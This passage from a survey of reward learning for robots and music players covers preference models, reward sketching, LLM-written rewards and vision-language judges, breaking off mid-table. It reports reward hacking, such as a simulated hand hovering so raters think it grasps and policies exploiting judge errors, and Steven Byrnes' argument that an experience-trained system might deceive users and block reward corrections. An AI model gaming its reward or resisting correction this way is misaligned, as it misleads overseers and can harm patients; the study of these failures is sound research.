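3. They labelled pairs of attempts from the same scene and fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model's inputs were the compressed cloud and the position of the instrument's tip.
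4. They trained a policy on this reward by reinforcement learning, still in simulation.

They also tested an easier task in which the robot had to touch two spheres in any order.

The policies trained on a reward learned from ranked poor attempts succeeded about 80% of the time on both tasks, compared with 85% (spheres) and almost 90% (cutting) for policies trained on the true reward. Karimi and colleagues report improvements of 64.13% and 44.70% over behavioural cloning from the same number of expert demonstrations. Cloning therefore succeeded about half the time if these are relative gains, or only about 16% and 35% of the time if they are percentage points.

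The sphere task needed 6,525 comparisons to reach 80%, and the cutting task needed 815. At four seconds per comparison, about the pace of Christiano's contractors, these would take roughly seven hours and just under one hour. Ranking could be quicker than comparing pair by pair, since putting 30 attempts in order supplies 435 comparisons.

The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on a real robot arm with two pieces of cow muscle. For each trial, the policy generated 200 possible paths, and the robot followed the one with the highest predicted reward. When the robot stopped moving closer, a hand-written program swung the instrument left and right to make the cut. This worked in five of seven trials. In the other two, the instrument stopped just short because the real tissue produced point clouds unlike the simulated ones, and the network reconstructed them poorly.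 Five successes in seven trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 29% to 96%.

The labels in this study came from a formula rather than from people. It scores an attempt by how close the instrument comes to the attachment point, without error or inconsistency. The experiments therefore show that a reward model can recover, from incomplete views, a goal that a program could already compute in the simulator. A surgeon would also care about burns to the surrounding tissue, and two surgeons might rank the same attempts differently. Karimi and colleagues cite evidence that untrained people rate basic robotic exercises much as experts do, and they list a study with non-expert raters as future work.

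### Drawing a curve of progress

A comparison of two clips yields only one answer. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) collected more feedback from each video by having an annotator draw a curve while moving through a recording of a robot at work. The curve runs between 0 and 1 and shows how close the robot is to finishing the task at each moment, with a band at the top of the scale marking success. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

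Annotators agreed well about which moments in a video were better than others, but often not about how high to draw the curve. The researchers therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order. Whenever a sketch puts frame $q$ more than 0.2 above frame $t$, the model has to rate $q$ at least 0.1 higher, and any shortfall counts as a loss:

$$\max\{0,\; r(t) - r(q) + 0.1\}$$

The loss is 0.05 if the model rates the frames 0.45 and 0.50, and zero if it rates them 0.45 and 0.60. A second term trains the model to match the annotator's judgment of which frames show success.

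Cabi and colleagues had stored more than 400 hours of robot recordings made for many different purposes, and the reward model could score these for a new task. For stacking a green object on a red one, people sketched rewards for 1,201 episodes, and the model then scored 37,900 episodes. A policy trained only on these stored recordings lifted the green object in 80% of real attempts and stacked it in 60%. With green objects it had never encountered, it lifted them in 50% of attempts and stacked them in 40%. Each figure comes from ten starting positions. Nearly all policies trained only on recordings of the task itself failed completely, so reusing unrelated recordings was essential.

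In another experiment, a robot practised plugging a USB stick into a computer while a person refined the reward. With 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches, the robot reached a success rate above 80% within eight hours.

The method suits tasks in which a single frame shows how much of the task the robot has completed. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to use where speed matters or where the movement repeats, as in walking. Stitching looks like a better fit, but the annotator can only record visible progress in the curve.

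SARM, a system published in 2025, uses a related idea for folding T-shirts. People mark the stages of the task in recorded demonstrations, and a reward model learns from these marks to estimate progress. The developers then used the estimates to give more weight to the better parts of the demonstrations. Their robot folded 83% of shirts that started flat and 67% of crumpled ones, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary behavioural cloning.

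### Corrections by hand and in words

Someone who watches a robot arm carry a cup too high above a table can simply push it down. In 2017 Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues treated such a push as information about the person's goal. As in feature matching, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory, and after each push the program changes the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\,f(\tau_{\text{corrected}}) - f(\tau_{\text{robot}})\,]$$

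Suppose the features are the height in centimetres and the tilt of the cup in degrees, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The person pushes the arm from 30 cm down to 10 cm, so the weight on height falls by 0.2 and the robot will carry the cup lower. But she also tips the cup by 5 degrees as she pushes, so the weight on tilt rises by 0.05 and the robot becomes slightly more likely to spill the coffee. After each push, a later version of the method changes only the weight on the feature she most likely meant to correct.

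A push can also count as a comparison, since the person evidently prefers the new path to the old one. It also shows what she wants changed and by roughly how much, which a choice between two clips does not. But it doesn't show how widely the correction applies. She may want every cup carried low, or only this one because it was passing over a laptop.

Corrections in words are less precise. Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar proposed a method, also called COACH, in which a person only says whether the robot's last action should have been larger or smaller, and the program shifts the policy by a fixed step in that direction. Kim and colleagues' gallbladder robot accepts whole sentences, but it needed recordings of matching movements to learn what the sentences mean.

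The third kind of correction, in which a person takes the controls, seems to have produced the strongest recent results on physical robots. In HIL-SERL, a system that Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, a person takes over whenever the robot gets stuck, and the robot learns from both the person's actions and its own. The reward comes from a classifier that people have trained to recognise success in camera images. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded nearly every time at jobs such as precision assembly. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation.

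Also in 2025, the company Physical Intelligence trained a general-purpose robot policy, π\*0.6, on demonstrations, takeovers and its own attempts, which people had labelled as successes or failures. The company reports that this more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding boxes.

Neither system uses human comparisons of clips. A label of success or failure is enough because anybody can see at the end whether a box is folded. The robot also practises on boxes, so its mistakes do little harm. When a surgical robot works on a patient, not everybody can see at the end whether it succeeded, and its mistakes can seriously harm the patient.

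### When to ask

Every label takes up someone's time, and a system can try to ask only for the useful ones. In active reinforcement learning, the system observes a reward only if it pays a fixed cost $c$. Krueger and colleagues study this first for repeated choices among a few options. Over $n$ choices the system tries to minimise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^{*} - R_t + c\,Q_t)$$

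where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the system asks and 0 if it doesn't. It receives every reward either way but learns nothing from those it does not observe.

The best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop permanently, because an answer is worth less when fewer choices remain to be made. Deciding when to stop is hard because a single answer rarely changes which option looks best, so a rule that considers only the next answer will stop too early. Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many answers it would take to change the decision, and compares their total cost with the reward at stake.

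A music player might choose between two playlists every evening and be able to ask the listener for a rating, with each request counted as a loss of 0.5 points because it bothers her. With 200 evenings left, the player estimates that settling on the current favourite would lose 10 points in total, because the other playlist may be better. Changing its choice would take about eight answers, which would lose only 4 points, so it asks. With 40 evenings left, settling would lose only 2 points, so if the player still needs eight answers, it should not ask.

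Learning is harder when each request for feedback reduces the learner's total reward. In ordinary repeated choices, the worst-case loss grows roughly as $n^{1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of choices. With a penalty for each observation, it grows as $n^{2/3}$. For 10,000 choices, ignoring constants, the losses are 100 and 464. Some situations aren't worth asking about. Every chess game starts from the same position, so rating that position can't improve anyone's play. Krueger and colleagues tested their ideas only in very small problems and assumed that answers arrive immediately, but most of what matters about an operation can't be judged until later.

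Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simpler rule on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The robot requests a correction only if its progress has stalled or reversed. It succeeded every time, with half as many corrections as a robot that always asked and also always succeeded. Without any help, the success rate was 61%. A robot that asked at random also succeeded every time and used slightly fewer corrections than the selective one, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the task. The rule also needs a measure of progress, in this case the distance to the cube, and finding such a measure for a harder task is much of the problem.

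Choosing questions at random also worked fairly well in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. They trained three reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

Choosing questions carefully seems more worthwhile when the important situations are rare or dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the system make up the behaviour it asks about. It first learns from recorded experience to predict what follows each action. It then generates imaginary trajectories and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds:

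- behaviour about which several reward models disagree
- behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which may turn out to be bad
- behaviour with a very low predicted reward, to check that the model has the right idea of danger
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far

In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. During training it always started near the goal, so it almost never reached the trap. Systems that got feedback only on their real experience learned nothing about the trap, and they failed 75% of the time when they later had to start beside it. The system that used imaginary trajectories learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and it never entered the trap.

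A surgeon could similarly label a simulated cut through an artery without anyone cutting a real one. But the simulation has to predict correctly what the tissue does next, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that the system learn this from records of past failures. Imaginary behaviour can also become too strange for a person to judge, and in a car-racing game the method worked best when the behaviour stayed realistic. All these tests replaced human users with programs that knew the true reward, so the tests could not measure how often real people would be confused.

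### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

A reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still teach a robot to do the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot to feed a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model could therefore predict the preferences about equally well from the distance to the mouth or from how far forward the spoon had moved, and it learned the second. In simplified numbers:

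| Position of the spoon | Reward based on distance | Reward the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm past the mouth | −10 | +10 |

The two rewards agree on every example from in front of the face, but a robot that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the patient's head. The electrocautery robot extrapolated in the same way when it went closer to the right place than any demonstration, though here going further in the same direction was wrong.

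Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in three tasks, each with 52,326 comparisons:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of its policy | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The accuracy figures were high because the new comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training ones. Training a policy to maximise the learned reward leads to behaviour outside that range. In the reaching task, for example, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast, because speed was slightly associated with success in the training data. The learned rewards were higher for these bad policies than for the good ones, so the failure was not due to a poor search.

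The preferences in this study came from the true reward functions, so they were cleaner than a person's would be. When the researchers made some of them noisy or wrong, the policies got much worse while the accuracy stayed high. Removing irrelevant inputs helped in the reaching task. Penalising the policy for straying from familiar behaviour made things worse in the researchers' test, because the policy exploited the penalty as well.

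A more promising remedy is to have people judge what the policy does. A person who saw the spoon pass the patient's ear would mark it down. Cabi and colleagues collected such judgements routinely. Their early policies often behaved badly in ways the reward model scored highly, so annotators sketched rewards for some of those episodes and the researchers retrained the model. Two or three rounds were usually enough for their tasks. This method requires that the robot can safely make a few mistakes and that a person notices them.

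### What the rater cannot see

Raters sometimes approve behavior that only looks correct. OpenAI's researchers trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object. Training made whatever raters approved of more common, and this trick was apparently easier to find than a real grasp. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth.

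The same thing could happen with the two suturing controllers from earlier. Controller B is faster than A and moves the instrument less, but it pulls on the tissue with 9 newtons of force, compared with 2 for A. On video, most people would probably prefer B. If 80% of them do, the best-fitting reward is 1.39 points higher for B, and collecting ten times as many comparisons would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Christiano and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Their robotics tasks normally include a penalty for large motor forces, but they removed it because people cannot see such forces in a video.

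A hospital could display the force next to the picture so that raters can take it into account, but the reward model then needs the force reading too. Tien and colleagues tested a similar omission in the feeding task, where the preferences depended partly on whether food stayed on the spoon. When they hid the food from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate dropped from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot with the same limited view, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the robot could do the task without the missing information, but the reward model needed it to learn what to reward.

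## Reward functions written or judged by AI models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried using AI models for parts of the work. A language model can write a reward function as code and revise it after each round of training. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can score a recording of an attempt.

### One cycle of Eureka

Most practitioners design rewards by trial and error, and Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated that process with the language model GPT-4. A cycle goes as follows:

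1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function. The code lists the quantities that a reward could use, such as the position of a fingertip.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
3. The program trains a policy under each one and scores the policy with a fitness function, the $F$ of the reward design problem.
4. It keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest and sends GPT-4 a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training.
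5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the program tests them in the same way. A full search has five rounds.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a real example of eight candidate reward functions for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. The policy trained with the best candidate succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the one trained with the worst never succeeded. The best reward function had separate parts for reaching the button and pressing it, so the language model could adjust each part based on how that part had changed during training.

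Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, and on 83% of them its rewards produced better policies than rewards written by experts. When Eureka started from human-written rewards, it improved them, even if they were poor. The researchers suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. This fits Booth and colleagues' experiment, where a participant gave hunger and thirst values that looked sensible, but the creature learned to drink for ever.

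But step 3 requires a fitness function $F$ that a program can compute. On 20 of the 29 tasks, $F$ was a yes-or-no test of success built into the simulator. Eureka can therefore find a good reward function when somebody has already defined success, but nobody has done that for choosing music for a listener's evening or for a patient's recovery from surgery.

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the fitness function $F$ with a person, who watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and described in words what it should change. Of 20 raters who compared the result with Eureka's original runner, 15 preferred the new one, although it was slower (5.58 against 7.53 on the simulator's measure of speed). The fitness function had rewarded speed, but most of the raters apparently cared more about a stable run.

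### Six methods and thirty design choices

Many researchers have since proposed changes to Eureka's procedure. *A Bird's-Eye View*, published in October 2026, compares six methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the reward functions.

| Method | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Eureka | revises the best candidate from each round |
| REvolve | keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones within a group |
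| RF-Agent | keeps a tree of earlier rewards and returns to promising branches |
| R\* | swaps parts between rewards and refits their numbers |
| CARD | writes one reward per round and does not train on it if it ranks stored failures above successes |
| RDA | divides the task into subtasks and has a vision-language model score images of each policy |

Every method except RDA used scores supplied with the benchmark during the search. CARD trained four policies per search, and the other methods trained 40. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and did worse than RDA on the fourth. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

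The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks by switching each one on in the methods where it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- using the version of the policy that scored highest under its own reward at any point in training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- including the previous four turns of the conversation in the prompt

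Most of the others, including many that the researchers invented, had small or uncertain effects. This may be partly because the candidates in a round can be less varied than they look. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) gives an example from Eureka in which two of the 16 reward functions had the same logic under different names.

Combining simple choices also worked well. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and arrived at ERA-U, which ranks candidates only by the vision-language model's scores. It did better overall than every earlier method except REvolve. ERA-S, a version that ranks candidates by the benchmark's reward instead, did best. A program can therefore search for rewards without a computed success measure, at least on simulated tasks like these, but it does better with one.

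More revisions did not generally bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward function, and closeness to that function hardly predicted how well a policy performed. In the earlier experiments on thirst and worms, the most useful reward for learning also differed from the designer's goal.

### Playlist rules from interviews

In *Adding the expert touch*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Balaram (2025) tested whether language models could turn music curators' unwritten knowledge about playlists into code. She interviewed music experts at XITE, a music video company, and gave versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude either the transcripts or a summary of them. The models wrote reward functions with weighted parts for qualities such as popularity and the flow from one song to the next. All three models wrote similar, general parts when given summaries, and more varied and detailed ones when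 given full transcripts.

Balaram then trained a playlist generator on each reward function. She compared the playlists with 1,000 acceptable orders, derived from the experts' lists and the groups of songs the experts treated as interchangeable. When the generators started from an empty list, those trained on the language models' rewards matched the experts significantly better than one trained on a hand-written reward, and better than a simple program that picked similar songs. When the first song was provided, the similarity program did about as well over the first ten songs and best over the first twenty.

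This is some evidence that a language model can extract usable rules from what experts say about their work. But success in the thesis meant agreement with professional curators, and no listeners judged the results. A playlist can closely match a professional's and still be wrong for a listener who has just had bad news.

### One cycle with a model as judge

RDA, in the version tested by *A Bird's-Eye View*, shows how a vision-language model can replace the fitness function:

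1. The model divides the written task into subtasks, such as reaching a drawer's handle and pulling it.
2. Each trained policy attempts the task three times, and the program takes twenty evenly spaced images from an attempt.
3. The model scores the images on each subtask and writes comments.
4. The program keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and the language model uses the comments to revise it.

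In a 1,000-step attempt, the images are about 50 steps apart, so a brief, hard push could happen entirely between two of them.

The model's score can also serve directly as the reward. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score whole videos from 1 (no progress towards the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. They also created examples by cutting successful videos short.

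They then let a real robot arm practise with rewards from different sources. The figures are success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The specialised model was a fairly good substitute for a person, while Google's more general robotics model was a poor one.

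ReWiND, a 2025 method, rewards every frame instead of giving one score at the end. Its reward model takes a written instruction and a video and estimates progress from 0 to 1, much like the curves that Cabi and colleagues' annotators drew. According to Robohub's *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers, the model needs only five demonstrations per training task. To produce examples of failure, the researchers play part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. The robot can then practise a new task given only a written description. About an hour of practice raised a real two-armed robot's average success rate across five tasks from 12% to 68%.

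ReWiND acknowledges that its method still relies on a separate signal for whether an attempt has succeeded. Reversed video is also a limited source of failures. It can teach a model that putting a cup back where it came from is a step backwards, but reversing a video of a successful operation doesn't show what a torn blood vessel looks like.

### How well the models judge

Liang, Lin and colleagues appear to have run the most thorough test from 2026, in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They showed 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks to 27 evaluators, including general-purpose models and models trained to judge robots. People had marked when each robot completed part of its task and when it lost progress, for instance by dropping an object. The table gives results for some of the evaluators. In the first column, 1 means the evaluator ranked the attempts from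 least to most complete in the correct order, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the correct one.

| Evaluator | Agreement on final results | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
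| RoboReward (smaller version) | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |

The best models are useful for choosing among finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. But it missed about three-quarters of the setbacks that occurred during the attempts. When given two images at a time instead of the whole sequence, it detected 36% of setbacks, but only a third of the setbacks it reported were real.

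Mistakes that look like progress were especially hard to detect. The general-purpose models detected dropped objects fairly often but rarely detected when a robot put an object in the wrong place. In one video, a robot knocked over the shelf it was filling with books, and two of nine evaluators gave it a higher reward at the end than before the accident.

Some common tests would not reveal these weaknesses. One measures whether a model's scores rise steadily during a successful attempt. A program that tracked only elapsed time got a perfect score on this test, although it could not rank final results or detect any setbacks. ReWiND used a similar measure but also tested whether its model could distinguish failures from successes and whether robots could learn from it.

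None of the 27 evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. Nearly all of them became less accurate when the robot or an object hid part of the scene. Most evaluators that compared two images at a time reported progress even when the images showed nothing of the task. During surgery, blood, smoke or instruments often block the view.

### Training against a judge

An occasional wrong score does little harm when a person uses the scores to pick the best of several videos. The risk is greater in training, because training makes any behaviour that scores well more common, even if the score is wrong. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, with Robometer's scores as the reward. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also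 rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the robot trained on the simulator's own test of success instead, its success rate rose by 13.9 points and its wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

A formula for training that keeps the policy near its starting behaviour explains the result:

$$P_{\text{new}} \propto P_{\text{old}} \; e^{\,r/\beta}$$

$P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of an attempt before and after training, $r$ is its score, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. In an invented example, a robot opens the right drawer 20% of the time, the wrong one 15% of the time, and none in the remaining 65%. The model scores any opened drawer 0.8 and everything else 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, training raises the chance of opening the right drawer to about 39% and the wrong one to about 29%, with both increases coming from attempts that used to open nothing.

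A developer who checked only the success rate would have seen a good result. Robometer's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because in most of the experiment's failures no drawer opened, and these failures were easy to recognise. The trained policies behaved the same way on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials.

Luo and colleagues almost eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures by redrawing each video with every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, then scoring the redrawn version. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer no longer appeared to open anything. In surgery, the equivalent error would be placing a clip well but on the wrong vessel. The same method could help if the instruction identified the right vessel, but not if the robot had to choose the vessel itself.

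### Two people check the scores

A judge or a benchmark may also reward behaviour that people would reject. For *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies on whether the robot completed the task, and most of them also on whether it did so in the way they expected. The correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmarks' scores depended on the kind of task:

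| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moves objects) | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies move or balance) | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot cares for a patient) | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks and crawls) | 0.26 |

The two low correlations have different explanations. On the care tasks, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark because the robot appeared to be in the right place and they often could not see whether its tool was touching the patient. The benchmark was therefore probably the more accurate measure of contact. On the humanoid tasks, the raters gave lower scores because the benchmark rewarded upright forward movement that they did not consider walking. The researchers confirmed this by writing policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place and still earned high rewards, so the raters' scores were the better measure of walking.

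In the most alarming case, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force at one point. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms, and the researchers say it would cause severe pain. The policy scored badly on Assistax's separate measure representing the patient's preferences, but the main reward did not penalise the force enough to prevent it.

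The vision-language model was least reliable on good policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that depends on such a model may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good.

Both raters helped write the paper, so they knew its purpose and were more familiar with the tasks than most people, but they did not know which method had produced each clip. Their ratings of task completion agreed well (a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips both rated), while their ratings of how natural the behaviour looked agreed less well (0.54 on 17 clips). As robotics researchers, the two also cannot represent what patients or nurses would accept. The correlation for the care tasks is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.76. The study gives good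 evidence that high scores can go with bad behaviour, since a few clear cases are enough to show that, but it cannot establish how often this happens.

### Rewards from measured consequences

In *The Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue for what they call grounded rewards, which are based on measurements of what happened instead of a judge's opinion. If a person scores an action before anyone has observed its consequences, the system cannot discover a strategy that the person underestimates. The same would apply to an AI judge. With grounded rewards, a fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's own reports also count if they describe a consequence, such as how tired she felt after exercising.

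The user's feedback determines which measurements matter. A neural network combines them into a reward, the system learns to maximise that reward, and a second process adjusts the network to increase the user's satisfaction. This satisfaction replaces $F$ in the reward design problem. Silver and Sutton expect a little feedback to support a lot of learning from the measurements. They also think people could correct a bad reward function gradually, before it causes a disaster.

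In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a capable system trained this way would have reason to deceive or manipulate its user to get good feedback, and to prevent people from correcting its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model partly supports both sides, because regular corrections help in it, but only while people can keep up with the system.

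For music, the proposal works best when the listener wants something measurable. If she wants to fall asleep, a watch can record roughly when she does, and the player can learn which songs help. If she wants to enjoy the next hour, the only direct evidence is her own report, and she will not report on every song. The player might also learn to ask for a rating just after an old favourite, when she is likely to rate it highly. These errors do little harm, though, because she can complain or switch the player off.

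In surgery, leaks, infections and the patient's pain a month later are the kind of consequences Silver and Sutton have in mind, and they are better measures than a score for how neat the operation looks on video. But they appear late, and most are so rare that even comparing two policies could take hundreds of patients. Gradually correcting the reward fails here even if the robot never deceives anyone, because the feedback is too slow and a later correction does not help the patients whom the earlier version harmed.

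### The difficulties that remain

AI models help most with knowledge that people have but cannot program. A curator can describe her work in an interview, a user can describe what looks wrong with a robot's run, and a language model can turn either description into code. The model can also write a new reward function for each request at run time, when the listener knows their mood. When one action affects several people who disagree, someone still has to decide whose preference counts.

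The weight a language model assigns to force is a guess, just as a programmer's would be. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes that people narrow the guess by comparing results. In the suturing example, if a surgeon prefers controller A to B, the penalty must be more than about 4.3 points per newton. Suppose a third controller takes 50 seconds, moves 70 cm and pulls with 5 newtons. If she prefers it to A, the penalty must be below 5. Together, the two answers place the penalty between about 4.3 and 5 points per newton, provided that she knows the forces and that a fixed penalty per newton is reasonable.

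A vision-language model, like a human rater, cannot judge a result that the camera does not show. Developers can add a force reading to the model's input, and *A Bird's-Eye View* recommends supplying such measurements. But no input available during an operation shows whether the join will leak the following week. Developers still have to wait for that result, whether a model writes the reward code or scores the operation itself.

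## Combining sources when the goal is uncertain

No single signal, whether a skipped song, a saved song or an occasional typed request, is enough for a music player to determine what a listener wants. Likewise, a surgical robot cannot learn everything it needs from one demonstration or from a reward function written in advance. A system could learn more by combining several sources, but it needs a common way to interpret sources as different as skipped songs and reward functions.

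### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice. The person had certain options, and she probably took one that was good by her own standards. To use this, a system needs the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ and a translation $\psi$ that turns each option into robot behaviour. If her reward function is $r$, the probability that she chooses option $c$ is

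$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the best option. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never makes a mistake.

This is the Bradley-Terry model when the options are two clips, and the maximum-entropy formula for demonstrations when the options are all possible trajectories. Other kinds of feedback fit too, though their options are less obvious.

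| What the person does | What she could have done | How the system translates her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the robot's arm | Push it differently | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | The robot stays where it is, instead of finishing its path |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Give another instruction | Any path that keeps off the rug |
| Presses "bad" | Press "good" | The path she expected, instead of the one the robot took |

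When someone switches off a robot that uses the formula, the robot stops and also learns that standing still was better than what it was about to do. If it treated the switch only as a command to stop, it might repeat the mistake later. The options a person did not choose also help the robot interpret instructions. A robot that never moves obeys "do not go into the water", but its owner probably did not want that, because they could have told it to stay put.

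### Two signals from one listener

In an invented example, a listener has made a playlist of songs that are all both calm and familiar. The playlist fits "she wants familiar songs" and "she wants calm songs" equally well, so the player gives each a probability of 0.5. It then plays a loud familiar song, and she skips it. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.2 if she wanted familiar songs and 0.7 if she wanted calm ones. By Bayes' rule,

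$$P(\text{calm} \mid \text{skip}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.78$$

Later the player offers her a choice between a calm new song and a loud familiar one, and she picks the calm one. If that choice has probability 0.3 under "familiar" and 0.8 under "calm", the same rule raises the probability of "calm" from 0.78 to 0.90.

Jeon and colleagues point out that multiplying the evidence like this assumes the two signals are independent once the goal is known. If she had a headache all evening, it could explain both the skip and the comparison, and 0.90 would be too high.

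The result also depends on $\beta$, which somebody has to estimate or guess. If the programmer doubled it, the probabilities of a skip would change from 0.2 and 0.7 to about 0.06 and 0.84, and the skip alone would raise "calm" to 0.93. If she halved it, the skip would raise "calm" only to 0.64. The model may also leave out a reason for skipping. For example, if the listener had heard the song an hour earlier, she might have skipped it with probability 0.7 either way. Then the skip would not be evidence, and the correct probability of "calm" after the comparison would be 0.73.

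Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. Combining more sources does not remove this risk, because interpreting each source requires its own assumptions about what the person could have done and how carefully she chose.

A system can also use the formula to decide what kind of feedback to ask for. It calculates how much each kind is expected to narrow down the goal, and can take into account how much of the person's time it would take. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated environments, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. They add that a person's choice of feedback type is also informative. If a music app has both a skip button and a "never play this again" button, a listener who only skips probably doesn't hate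 the song.

### A written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this reasoning to a reward function that a designer wrote. Their engineer Alice chose her reward because it produced good behaviour on lawns and dirt paths, where she expected the robot to drive. The robot should therefore take it as evidence about what she wants there and be careful elsewhere. In symbols,

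$$P(\tilde w \mid w^{*}, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,w^{*} \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\tilde w, \tilde M)\,]\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ stands for the weights Alice wrote, $w^{*}$ for the weights that express what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ for the environment she had in mind. $\xi$ is a trajectory the robot would follow in $\tilde M$ under her written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features. Alice is more likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it leads to in $\tilde M$ is good by her real standards.

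Alice's environment contained no lava, so a reward function that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that rewarded it. Her weights therefore give the robot no evidence about lava, and it should not take the lack of a penalty to mean that entering lava is acceptable.

Suppose the robot loses a point per move and can choose between a six-move route across two squares of lava and a ten-move route on dirt. It treats three values for a square of lava as equally plausible.

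| Value of a square of lava | Short route | Long route |
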